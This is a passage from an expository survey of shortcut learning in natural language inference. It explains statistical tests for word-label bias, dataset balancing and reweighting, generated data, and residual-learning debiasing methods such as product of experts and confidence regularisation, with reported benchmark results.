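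Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 SNLI words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5, which the word in the example would reach after roughly 400 occurrences. The pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used ignores the number of occurrences, so it picks out extreme words like "nobody" and misses common words with a slight bias. By the z-statistic, "for" and "to" have the strongest evidence of a link to neutral, and "there" has the strongest evidence of a link to entailment.

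To test whether models learn these biases, the researchers gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI one word at a time as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The high-z words also probably include blatant cues like "nobody", so the experiment doesn't show how much the slight biases matter by themselves.

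### Why more data does not help

Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias as it was. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. When a certain word turns up with the label the writer doesn't associate with it, the writer rejects the example with probability r and draws again. If r is 0.2, then of 200 examples with the word, the writer keeps all 100 with the expected label and 80 of the others. The expected label's share is now 100/180, or 56%. In general it is

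p = 1/(2 − r),

which doesn't depend on n, so any consistent habit eventually passes the significance threshold. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

The same model gives a condition for when edits remove a correlation. For edited examples that contain a given word, let e be the probability that the edit put the word there and s the probability that it changed the label. The share of the expected label among these edited examples is

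p = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

This equals ½ only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = ½. If r = 0, there was no bias to begin with. If e = 1, editors would have to insert every word wherever it was missing, which would produce nonsense. That leaves s = ½, so the practical advice is to change the label about half the time, whichever words the edit affects.

Contrast sets for two other tasks fit this advice. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable bias. In IMDb film reviews, edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews looked as biased as the originals.

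The condition applies to edited examples on their own. If every edit changes the label but leaves a word in place, the formula gives (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is as far from 1/2 as the original bias but in the opposite direction, so equal numbers of originals and edits balance exactly. Counterfactual augmentation relies on this. The derivation assumes that words, edits and label changes are independent, which Gardner and colleagues admit no human editor can achieve.

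### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument about single words to conclude that balancing, taken far enough, is self-defeating. If a word is a shortcut because context can change its effect, a pair of words is a shortcut for the same reason. Their example is a toy sentiment training set of four reviews.

| Review | Sentiment |
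|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet the definition of a competency problem. Yet a model can classify all four examples correctly by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" alone. So word pairs need balancing too, and by the same reasoning so do longer combinations.

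But combinations of words also carry meaning, so balancing them can remove the signal along with the shortcuts. Take a function of two binary digits that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The two digits together determine the answer, though neither predicts it alone. If every pair of digits had to occur equally often with both answers, no model could learn the function. Likewise, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text in a dataset would leave nothing to learn. Some intermediate level of balancing might remove the shortcuts and keep the signal, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a level exists and whether any algorithm could find it.

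They also doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. Data with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not teach a model the first of these defaults. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default does harm.

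This last objection has less force against balancing single words in natural language inference. A dataset can balance "gift" and "happy" separately and still have premises about gifts entail hypotheses about happiness. In SNLI, "cat" predicts contradiction, and a model loses no knowledge of the world if that correlation is removed. It loses such knowledge when combinations of words are balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, but they claim it can't remove them all. They would rather see data with more negation and sarcasm, models that can decline to answer, and less training on large labelled datasets.

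### Which correlations are spurious?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the definition instead. Suppose the reviewers in a restaurant dataset like pizza and often write "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive label, so both are shortcuts by the test above. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would, so only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. Its correlation with the label is also more likely to fail on new data, because reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

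A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone predicts the label, though changing either word in a review reverses that review's label.

Such balance would be very rare. If β₊ is the share of positive reviews without a negation and β₋ is the share of negative reviews without one, then negation is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective is uninformative only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = ½, which means that half of the reviews in each class contain a negation. A realistic grammar would add many more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that statistics can identify candidate shortcuts, but that deciding which of them are spurious takes a causal model of the task, or at least some knowledge of what the label depends on.

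Removing "not" from a natural language inference example often changes the label, so even the causal test doesn't settle whether the word is a shortcut. But a model still can't rely on the word's correlation with contradiction, because according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), that correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested how balancing affects irrelevant and necessary features. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some MultiNLI hypotheses. They chose word overlap as the necessary feature because changing the shared words usually changes the label. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa-large only on label-balanced examples that had the feature and tested it on examples that didn't.

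This made little difference for punctuation, but the model did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had never predicted the label in its training data. Recognizing a high-overlap entailment may take only knowing a synonym, such as "whole week" for "entire week", while a low-overlap one can require outside knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. Balancing had removed the correlation, but the model still hadn't learned what it needed to handle pairs without the cue.

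### Reweighting thousands of words

Most of these arguments use invented examples, but Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance real datasets by weighting the training examples. An optimiser chose weights that brought the labels as close as possible to equal shares among the examples containing each common word. For SNLI, this covered the 3,866 words that occur at least 100 times.

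The word "nobody", for example, is hard to balance because it appears in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training data and only 13 other examples. Balancing this word alone would require each of the 13 to count about 360 times as much as a contradiction. Across all the words, the method reduced the average gap between a label's share and an equal share from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. On MultiNLI, which had much less bias originally, it raised the gap from 2.2 points to 8.4, so the researchers trained no models on that version.

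They then trained RoBERTa-large on the reweighted SNLI. For the 50 or so words most strongly tied to each label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples with the word's usual label to its accuracy on those with another label. A permutation test gave the probability that the model would do at least this much better on the usual labels if its errors fell at random.

| Model and SNLI training data | Probability of the gap arising by chance |
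|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, original (three runs) | at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ |
| RoBERTa-large, reweighted (three runs) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Recurrent network without pretraining, original | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| Recurrent network without pretraining, reweighted | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

The models still did better on the usual labels. The recurrent networks did too, so pretraining was not the only cause. But these probabilities measure the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size, so we can't tell from them how much reweighting helped. Equal accuracy may also be unrealistic. The results of Joshi and colleagues suggest that even a model trained on balanced data can do worse on examples without the usual cue. Some of the exceptions may also be mislabeled. SNLI hypotheses with "favorite" are mostly neutral, because a photograph doesn't show what someone prefers, so a different label may be a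 mistake.

Part of the explanation is that reweighting removed only about 30% of the imbalance in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues suggest two further causes. Extra weight doesn't add variety, so there are still only 13 examples in which "nobody" doesn't signal contradiction. The weights that balanced single words also made pairs of words less balanced. In a random sample of 200 two-word phrases, the average gap rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. This went further than Schwartz and Stanovsky's prediction that balancing single words would leave pairs unbalanced. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough.

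### Generating what the data lack

New examples can add variety to a dataset in a way that reweighting existing ones cannot. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) combined a language model with the z-statistic.

1. Train GPT-2 on the dataset to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, with a penalty for hypotheses that would suit a wrong label.
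2. Generate millions of examples. Keep those for which a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data gives the intended label a probability above 95%.
3. Add the examples to a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, compute z for every feature in the dataset so far and list the 20 highest for each label. Reject any example with a feature on the list for its label.

The features are words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. The third step rejected about 85% of the examples GPT-2 generated from SNLI, so the researchers trained GPT-2 further to avoid these features. They either added the filtered examples to the original dataset or filtered the original as well.

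With both filtered, the highest z in SNLI fell from over 400 to about 17. That is still far above the significance threshold, but the size of the bias it indicates depends on how common the feature is. If a feature is present in a third of the 928,000 examples, a z of 17 means the label's share is only 1.4 percentage points above one third. A word that occurs 145 times would have the same z if all 145 examples had the same label, so the filter can miss strong biases in rare words. The hypothesis-only model was also trained on the original SNLI, and a new one trained on the filtered data might find other cues.

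Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on these datasets. They also combined the datasets with product of experts, a form of residual learning in which a bias-only model accounts for the shortcut during training. The HANS column shows results for models trained on versions of MultiNLI, averaged over the entailed and non-entailed halves.

| Training of BERT-base | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI-hard, matched | HANS |
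|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80.3% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Original data, product of experts | 82.9% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Original plus filtered new data | 81.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Filtered original plus filtered new data | 82.8% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| Product of experts with new data | 84.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% |

(In the last row, the SNLI model used the filtered original and the MultiNLI models the unfiltered one.)

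Changing the data worked about as well as changing the training, and doing both worked best. The combined results are less certain than the others because they come from single runs with settings chosen separately for each test set. The HANS scores for the new data also varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. Filtering the original data lowered accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test from 90.5% to 88.1%, but adding new data to the unfiltered original did not lower it.

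HANS measures more than the overlap shortcut. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT-base got 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MultiNLI's development data. They attribute the difference partly to constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MultiNLI. A gain on HANS may therefore come from better handling of unfamiliar grammar.

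In further tests on SNLI-hard, adding data or reducing bias alone achieved little. Filtering SNLI without generating new data left 127,000 examples, and training on them gave 80.5% accuracy, about the same as training on the full dataset. Adding over three million generated examples without the z-filter or the extra training of GPT-2 gave 80.8%. A mix of filtered original and generated examples gave 82.4%, even when it was no larger than the original SNLI. Stronger models gained less from the method. RoBERTa-large improved by 1.5 points on SNLI-hard, 2.9 on HANS and only 0.3 on the matched hard subset of MultiNLI.

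The filter works only on features that someone has listed. In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the list with a weak classifier trained on 2,000 examples, and count an example as biased if this classifier gives the right label a high probability. They sort the data into five groups by that probability, train GPT-2 to write examples for a given group, and use it to generate examples for the less biased groups. After five rounds, BERT-base scored 71.7% on HANS, up from 61.2%, and 73.8% with product of experts. Since their baseline is seven points higher than that of Wu and colleagues, the gains are not directly comparable.

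When Wang and colleagues always asked for the least biased group, GPT-2 produced a new pattern, in which the premise simply negated the hypothesis with "not". To counter this, they varied the group they asked for and retrained the weak classifier in every round. Without those two changes, the HANS score was 67.8%.

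## How does residual learning steer a model away from a known shortcut?

Residual learning trains a second model to use the shortcut, instead of balancing the dataset to make the shortcut useless. This bias-only model learns whatever the shortcut can predict, so the main model has little to gain from learning it too. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use only the main one. They need no new examples, but they do need to know the shortcut well enough to model it. Later methods relax this requirement.

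### Adding the scores

He and colleagues call their version DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting). It has three steps.

1. Train the bias-only model on features too poor to solve the task, such as the hypothesis alone or the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Then freeze it.
2. Train the main model on the full sentence pairs. For each pair, add the two models' scores for each label and compute the loss from the sums.
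3. Discard the bias-only model. On new data, use only the main model's scores.

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by making p(k), the probability of label k, proportional to the exponential of the score f(k). Write p_s for the bias-only model's probabilities, p_d for the main model's and p_a for those of the two together. Adding scores multiplies their exponentials, so

p_a(k) = p_s(k) · p_d(k) / Σⱼ p_s(j) · p_d(j).

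This combination is called a product of experts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) also proposed it for the same purpose at about the same time.

The formal definition of a shortcut explains why the main model should end up without it. The definition assumes that a pair's surface features b(x) and its meaning g(x) are independent given the label. If the labels are also equally common, the probability of a label given the whole pair is proportional to p(y | b(x)) · p(y | g(x)). When the bias-only model supplies the first factor and the product fits the training data, the main model has to supply the second. In the earlier example of a hypothesis with "not", the bias-only model accounts for the eight-to-one odds in favour of contradiction and the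 main model for the three-to-one odds in favour of entailment, so the main model predicts "entailment" when used on its own.

The effect on training shows up in the gradient. The loss for a pair with correct label y is

−log p_a(y) = −f_s(y) − f_d(y) + log Σⱼ exp(f_s(j) + f_d(j)).

The scores f_s are frozen, so only f_d can change. The derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's score for label k is p_a(k) − 1 if k is the correct label and p_a(k) if it isn't. Each update therefore pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to 1 − p_a(y) and every other score down in proportion to p_a(k). Ordinary training uses the same derivative with p_d in place of p_a.

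Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model gives them (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The products are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02, and dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives a p_a of about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04).

| Correct label | Score being pushed | Ordinary training | With the bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 (the shortcut is right) | Label 1 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
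| Label 2 (the shortcut is wrong) | Label 2 | +0.80 | +0.96 |
| Label 2 (the shortcut is wrong) | Label 1 | −0.60 | −0.92 |

The main model learns a fifth as much as usual from a pair that the bias-only model, which predicts from the shortcut alone, labels correctly, and more than usual from one that it labels incorrectly. The gradient is zero when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and training proceeds as usual when it gives every label the same probability.

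He and colleagues also write the method as ordinary training plus one extra term, −log Σₖ p_s(k) · p_d(k), which training pushes higher. By itself, this term rewards the main model for disagreeing with the bias-only model. Only the need to fit the data limits that disagreement, so a faulty bias-only model can cause over-correction.

### An injected cue

He et al. first tested DRiFt on a shortcut they controlled. They began every SNLI hypothesis with a label name and the word "and". The label was correct in a chosen share of the training pairs, called the cheating rate, and random in the rest and in all the test pairs. The bias-only model was a BERT classifier that saw the whole hypothesis, as if the researchers knew roughly where the shortcut was but not what it was.

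With ordinary training, BERT and two older networks, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA), stayed accurate at cheating rates up to about 60%, but at 90% their accuracy was about 20% lower than without the cue. With DRiFt, the largest drop was about 5%.

At a 100% cheating rate, every model scored at chance on the test set. An ordinary model can then label every training pair correctly from the cue, and DRiFt gives the main model no gradient because the bias-only model is already perfect. DRiFt depends on training examples that contradict the shortcut. Even at a 90% cheating rate, the random cues are wrong in about 37,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues found only 261 MultiNLI examples that contradict the overlap heuristic.

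The researchers also tried the ideal case, a bias-only model that receives only the cue. This amounts to deleting the pairs in which the cue reveals the label, and it beat ordinary training throughout. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model did less well and scored below ordinary training when there was no injected cue. The hypothesis-only model had also learned things that the main model needed.

### Word overlap

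For the overlap shortcut in MultiNLI, He and colleagues built a bias-only model from handcrafted features, including the words that the premise and hypothesis share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the proportion of all their words that are shared, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length. The model got every pair in the non-entailed half of HANS wrong, so it had captured the shortcut well.

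The table compares DRiFt with plain removal, which deletes the training pairs that the bias-only model classifies correctly. It gives MultiNLI accuracy and, for each HANS heuristic, the F1 scores for entailment and non-entailment. A label's F1 score combines recall, the share of pairs with that label that the model identifies, and precision, the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment.

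| Training of BERT-base | MultiNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| DRiFt, handcrafted features | 81.7% | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| Removal, handcrafted features | 51.7% | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

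He et al. conclude that DRiFt improves performance on non-entailed pairs without hurting it on entailed ones, but the F1 scores they report partly obscure a drop in accuracy on entailed pairs. Because half the HANS pairs are entailed, the accuracy on each class can be calculated from the two F1 scores. On lexical overlap, DRiFt with handcrafted features raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 4% to 62% and lowered it on entailed pairs from 99% to 87%. The average rose from 52% to 75%, so most of the gain is real, but the model over-corrected somewhat. It still relied largely on the subsequence heuristic, classifying only 27% of the non-entailed pairs in that category correctly.

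Removing every training pair that the handcrafted features classify correctly reversed the shortcut almost completely. On lexical-overlap pairs, the model got 96% of the non-entailed ones right but only 5% of the entailed ones. The features correctly classify about two thirds of MultiNLI, so removal deletes most high-overlap entailments, and high overlap then signals non-entailment in the remaining data. DRiFt keeps the pairs that removal would delete and reduces their influence on training.

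The hypothesis-only version had the best scores on lexical overlap, which is puzzling because a model that never sees the premise cannot detect overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained BERT against hypothesis cues with a product of experts. BERT's accuracy on HANS was 60.4%, compared with 61.9% after ordinary training. Longer training or chance may explain part of the gain that He and colleagues reported, because they trained BERT for eight passes over the data with DRiFt and four without, and their table gives no variation between runs.

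DRiFt did little for the negation shortcut. On the negation stress test, where an added clause contains "not", ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 2.4 for entailment. Training BERT with DRiFt and the handcrafted features, which include negation words, raised this only to 4.3. The paper reports that all debiased models improved on entailment in the stress tests, but the same model's score on the overlap stress test fell from 19.2 to 15.0. He et al. attribute this partly to the oddity of the added clauses, which a bias-only model cannot correct.

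### Reweighting and the learned mixture

A simpler option is to multiply each example's loss by 1 − p_s(y), which is small when the bias-only model gives the correct label a high probability. In the worked example, the weight is 0.2 when label 1 is correct, which reduces the push on its score from 0.40 to 0.08, as the product of experts does. When label 2 is correct, the weight is 0.9 and the push is 0.72, compared with 0.96 under the product of experts. The weight doesn't depend on which wrong label the bias-only model prefers.

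Clark and colleagues showed when this matters by adding tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses in three ways.

- *Indicator:* the first token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder:* the first token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three.
- *Dependent:* in 80% of the pairs, the first token names the correct label with 90% probability and the last token is "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the last token is "1".

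The bias-only model's only input was the first token. The table shows a recurrent network's accuracy on test data where the first token is unrelated to the label.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Random tokens in training as well | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

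Reweighting barely helped on the Excluder data. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about one half on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal. The product of experts, which uses the whole distribution, including the label that the token rules out, recovered most of the lost performance.

The product of experts did not work well on the Dependent data, which break its independence assumption. In these data, the last token indicates when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong. During training, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution in those cases by lowering its own score for the label indicated by the first token. This adjustment remained after the bias-only model was removed. The main model had therefore learned the reverse of the shortcut, and gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, rather than the 33% an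 unbiased model would have given it.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p_a(k) ∝ p_d(k) · p_s(k)^g(x).

The main model learns the exponent g(x) along with its other parameters. When g(x) = 1, the formula is the ordinary product of experts, and when g(x) = 0, the bias-only model has no effect. The exponent can't go below zero, since a negative exponent would reverse the shortcut. On the Dependent data, g(x) was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The main model's average probability for the named label was 34.5%, close to the unbiased value.

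The learned-mixin can fail if the main model learns the shortcut and sets g(x), the weight on the bias-only model's prediction, to zero everywhere. That happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with misleading sentences added to the passages. The average g(x) was 0.13, and the learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as the bias-only model's contribution gets closer to uniform. The penalty raised the average g(x) to 5.16 and F1 from 42.3 to 51.8, but lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD from 80.4 to 75.9. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so the gain is an optimistic estimate.

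For BERT on HANS, the order of the methods was different.

| Training of BERT-base | HANS | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Simple reweighting did best, but its lead of about one point over the product of experts means little because Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs. Overlap also suits reweighting because it points to one label instead of ruling one out.

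Some papers use the name "product of experts" for reweighting. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* weights each example by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label. Since c doesn't depend on which label is correct, an entailed pair with "nobody" in its hypothesis loses as much weight as a contradiction with the same word, even though the entailed pair is a counterexample worth keeping. The method lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy on SNLI from 89.3% to 89.1% and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right. The paper reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so the drop in agreement is hard to interpret.

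### Focal loss and joint training

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues made the strength of reweighting adjustable. Their debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by

(1 − p_s(y))^γ.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. The chosen value, γ = 2, gives a weight of 0.04 to a pair whose correct label has a bias-only probability of 0.8.

They also trained the two models together, as they did in their version of the product of experts. If the models share an encoder, the bias-only model's loss must not update it, or the encoder would learn the shortcut. Joint training saves a step but is not clearly more accurate. The jointly trained product of experts reached 66.3% on HANS, compared with 67.9% for Clark and colleagues' two-stage version.

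| Training of BERT-base | MultiNLI matched | HANS (four runs) | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% ± 1.9 | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% ± 0.6 | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% ± 0.2 | 89.6% | 83.0% |

The models in the two left-hand columns were trained on MultiNLI to avoid the overlap shortcut, and those in the other two were trained on SNLI to avoid relying on hypothesis cues. The researchers chose γ = 3 by looking at HANS scores. With that setting, accuracy on HANS rose to 72.0% and accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 82.8%.

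Overall accuracy dropped much more for a weaker main model, the recurrent network InferSent. The focal loss raised its accuracy on SNLI-hard from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered its accuracy on the whole SNLI test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. The hard subset is about a third of that set, so accuracy on the easy two thirds must have fallen from about 92% to 74%. The network had not learned to solve many of these easy pairs without the cues in the hypothesis.

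The researchers checked whether the gains carried over to other data by testing BERT models trained on SNLI on 12 other test sets. On ten of them, the focal loss added 0.7 to 1.7 points and the product of experts added 0.2 to 3.8 points. Neither method helped on the two parts of MultiNLI, whose cues resemble those of SNLI. The researchers used labelled examples from each dataset to set the strength of the debiasing for that dataset, which someone facing unfamiliar data could not do.

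A product of experts can also include several bias-only models, one for each shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried this, and *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) tested further combinations.

### Lower confidence instead of less training

Both reweighting and the product of experts reduce what the main model learns from easy pairs. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, attributed the loss of in-distribution accuracy to this reduction. When they added the bias-only model back to a main model trained with the product of experts, accuracy on MultiNLI returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the poor performance on HANS returned too. The main model had stopped learning the pairs that the bias-only model could handle.

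Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every pair in training but asks for less certainty on the easy ones. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT model, and record its probabilities p_t(k) for each training pair. Let β be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The new target for label k is

p_t(k)^(1−β) / Σⱼ p_t(j)^(1−β).

The main model, another BERT, then learns to reproduce these targets. If β is 0, the target is the teacher's own prediction. As β approaches 1, the target's probabilities become equal across all labels. Suppose the teacher gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and label 1 is correct. With β = 0.1, the target is about (0.87, 0.06, 0.06), and with β = 0.8, it is about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). In both cases, the main model still learns that label 1 is the best answer.

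The first two columns of the table show BERT models trained not to rely on hypothesis cues. The last column shows models trained not to rely on the overlap shortcut. HANS scores are averages over five runs.

| Training of BERT-base | MultiNLI matched | Hard subset of MultiNLI, matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 76.8% | 61.1% ± 1.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% ± 2.4 |
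| Product of experts | 83.5% | 79.8% | 69.2% ± 2.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6% | 78.3% | 69.1% ± 1.2 |

On HANS, confidence regularisation matched the product of experts and kept MultiNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Against hypothesis cues, it also preserved in-distribution accuracy but gained only half as much on the hard subset. Some of the benefit is unrelated to the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unmodified predictions, its HANS score still rose to 64.4%, and this rise was more than a third of the total gain.

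Confidence regularisation works less well when the shortcut is very common. Utama and colleagues tested it on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI, so most of the targets were close to uniform and gave the main model little to learn from. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs with nearly the same words, accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on pairs with the same meaning from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation lowered it only to 91.0%.

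The four groups' results for the product of experts on HANS agree more closely than they appear to in their separate tables. He and colleagues' F1 scores correspond to an average accuracy of about 52% for ordinary BERT and 69% for DRiFt with handcrafted features. The other groups started at 61–62% and reached 66–69%, so He and colleagues' larger gain comes mostly from a lower starting point. These scores measure only the model's answers. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes can extract the shortcut more easily from models trained in these ways than from ordinary ones.

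### When the bias-only model knows too much

All these methods assume that the bias-only model captures only the shortcut. He and colleagues tested one that clearly captures more, a bag-of-words classifier that uses every word of both sentences but ignores their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI. Although word order affects meaning, the words alone are enough to tell that a dog is an animal or that sleeping rules out running.

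| Main model, accuracy on SNLI | Ordinary training | DRiFt, hypothesis only | DRiFt, bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| DA | 85.3% | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The main model loses whatever the bias-only model has learned, whether that is a shortcut or a fact about meaning. DA also ignores word order, so there was little left for it to learn. BERT could learn more from the remaining signal, but it still lost six points.

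One response is to damage the meaning of the bias-only model's input before training it. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) reports that this makes the bias-only model rely less on meaning and the main model rely on it more. Another is to restrict the input, as in *DBR* (2025), where the bias-only model sees only the few words in each example that the paper identifies as shortcuts, and trains on at most 3,000 examples. *DBR* treats this model's high accuracy as evidence that it measures the shortcut well. But the bag-of-words classifier was also accurate, so high accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model relies on shortcuts or meaning.

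Even a perfect bias-only model may poorly predict how the main model would have solved a pair. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021), Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared an ordinary BERT model with a hypothesis-only one on MultiNLI pairs that both got right. They deleted one word at a time and measured how much each model's score for the correct label changed. On 32% of the 5,381 pairs, the two models relied on clearly different words. In one contradiction, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on "never", while the full model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such pairs less weight wastes training data.

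The mismatch was more common for entailments. For contradictions, the full model mostly used the same words as the hypothesis-only model, so the standard assumption holds better there. Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that a model that differs from the bias-only model may be using another shortcut. Their measurements also come from sentences with missing words, so Elazar and colleagues' objection to incomplete inputs applies to these measurements.

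The bias-only model can also capture the right cue but be too sure of it. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, start from the fact that the ideal main model under a product of experts is the true probability of each label divided by the bias-only model's probability:

p_d(k) ∝ p(k | x) / p_s(k).

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a sentence pair contains a cue but its meaning favours neither label. If 60% of training examples with that cue are contradictions, the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A well-calibrated bias-only model also gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the main model correctly gives equal probabilities. If the bias-only model is overconfident and gives 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios of true to predicted probabilities are 0.75 and 2, and the main model over-corrects, giving contradiction only 27%.

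Xiong and colleagues prove that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a certain threshold, the main model gives the answer that the meaning supports less often as that error grows. For two labels, they also show that the main model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full data justify. The handcrafted overlap model that Clark and colleagues used for MultiNLI was poorly calibrated.

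Their remedy adds a calibration step between the two stages of training. The simplest version divides the bias-only model's scores by a single number, chosen so that its probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely. They report that this consistently improved out-of-distribution accuracy in natural language inference and fact verification. Calibration corrects only the bias-only model's confidence, so a well-calibrated bag-of-words model would still keep the main model from learning part of the meaning.

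## What can be done when nobody has identified the shortcut?

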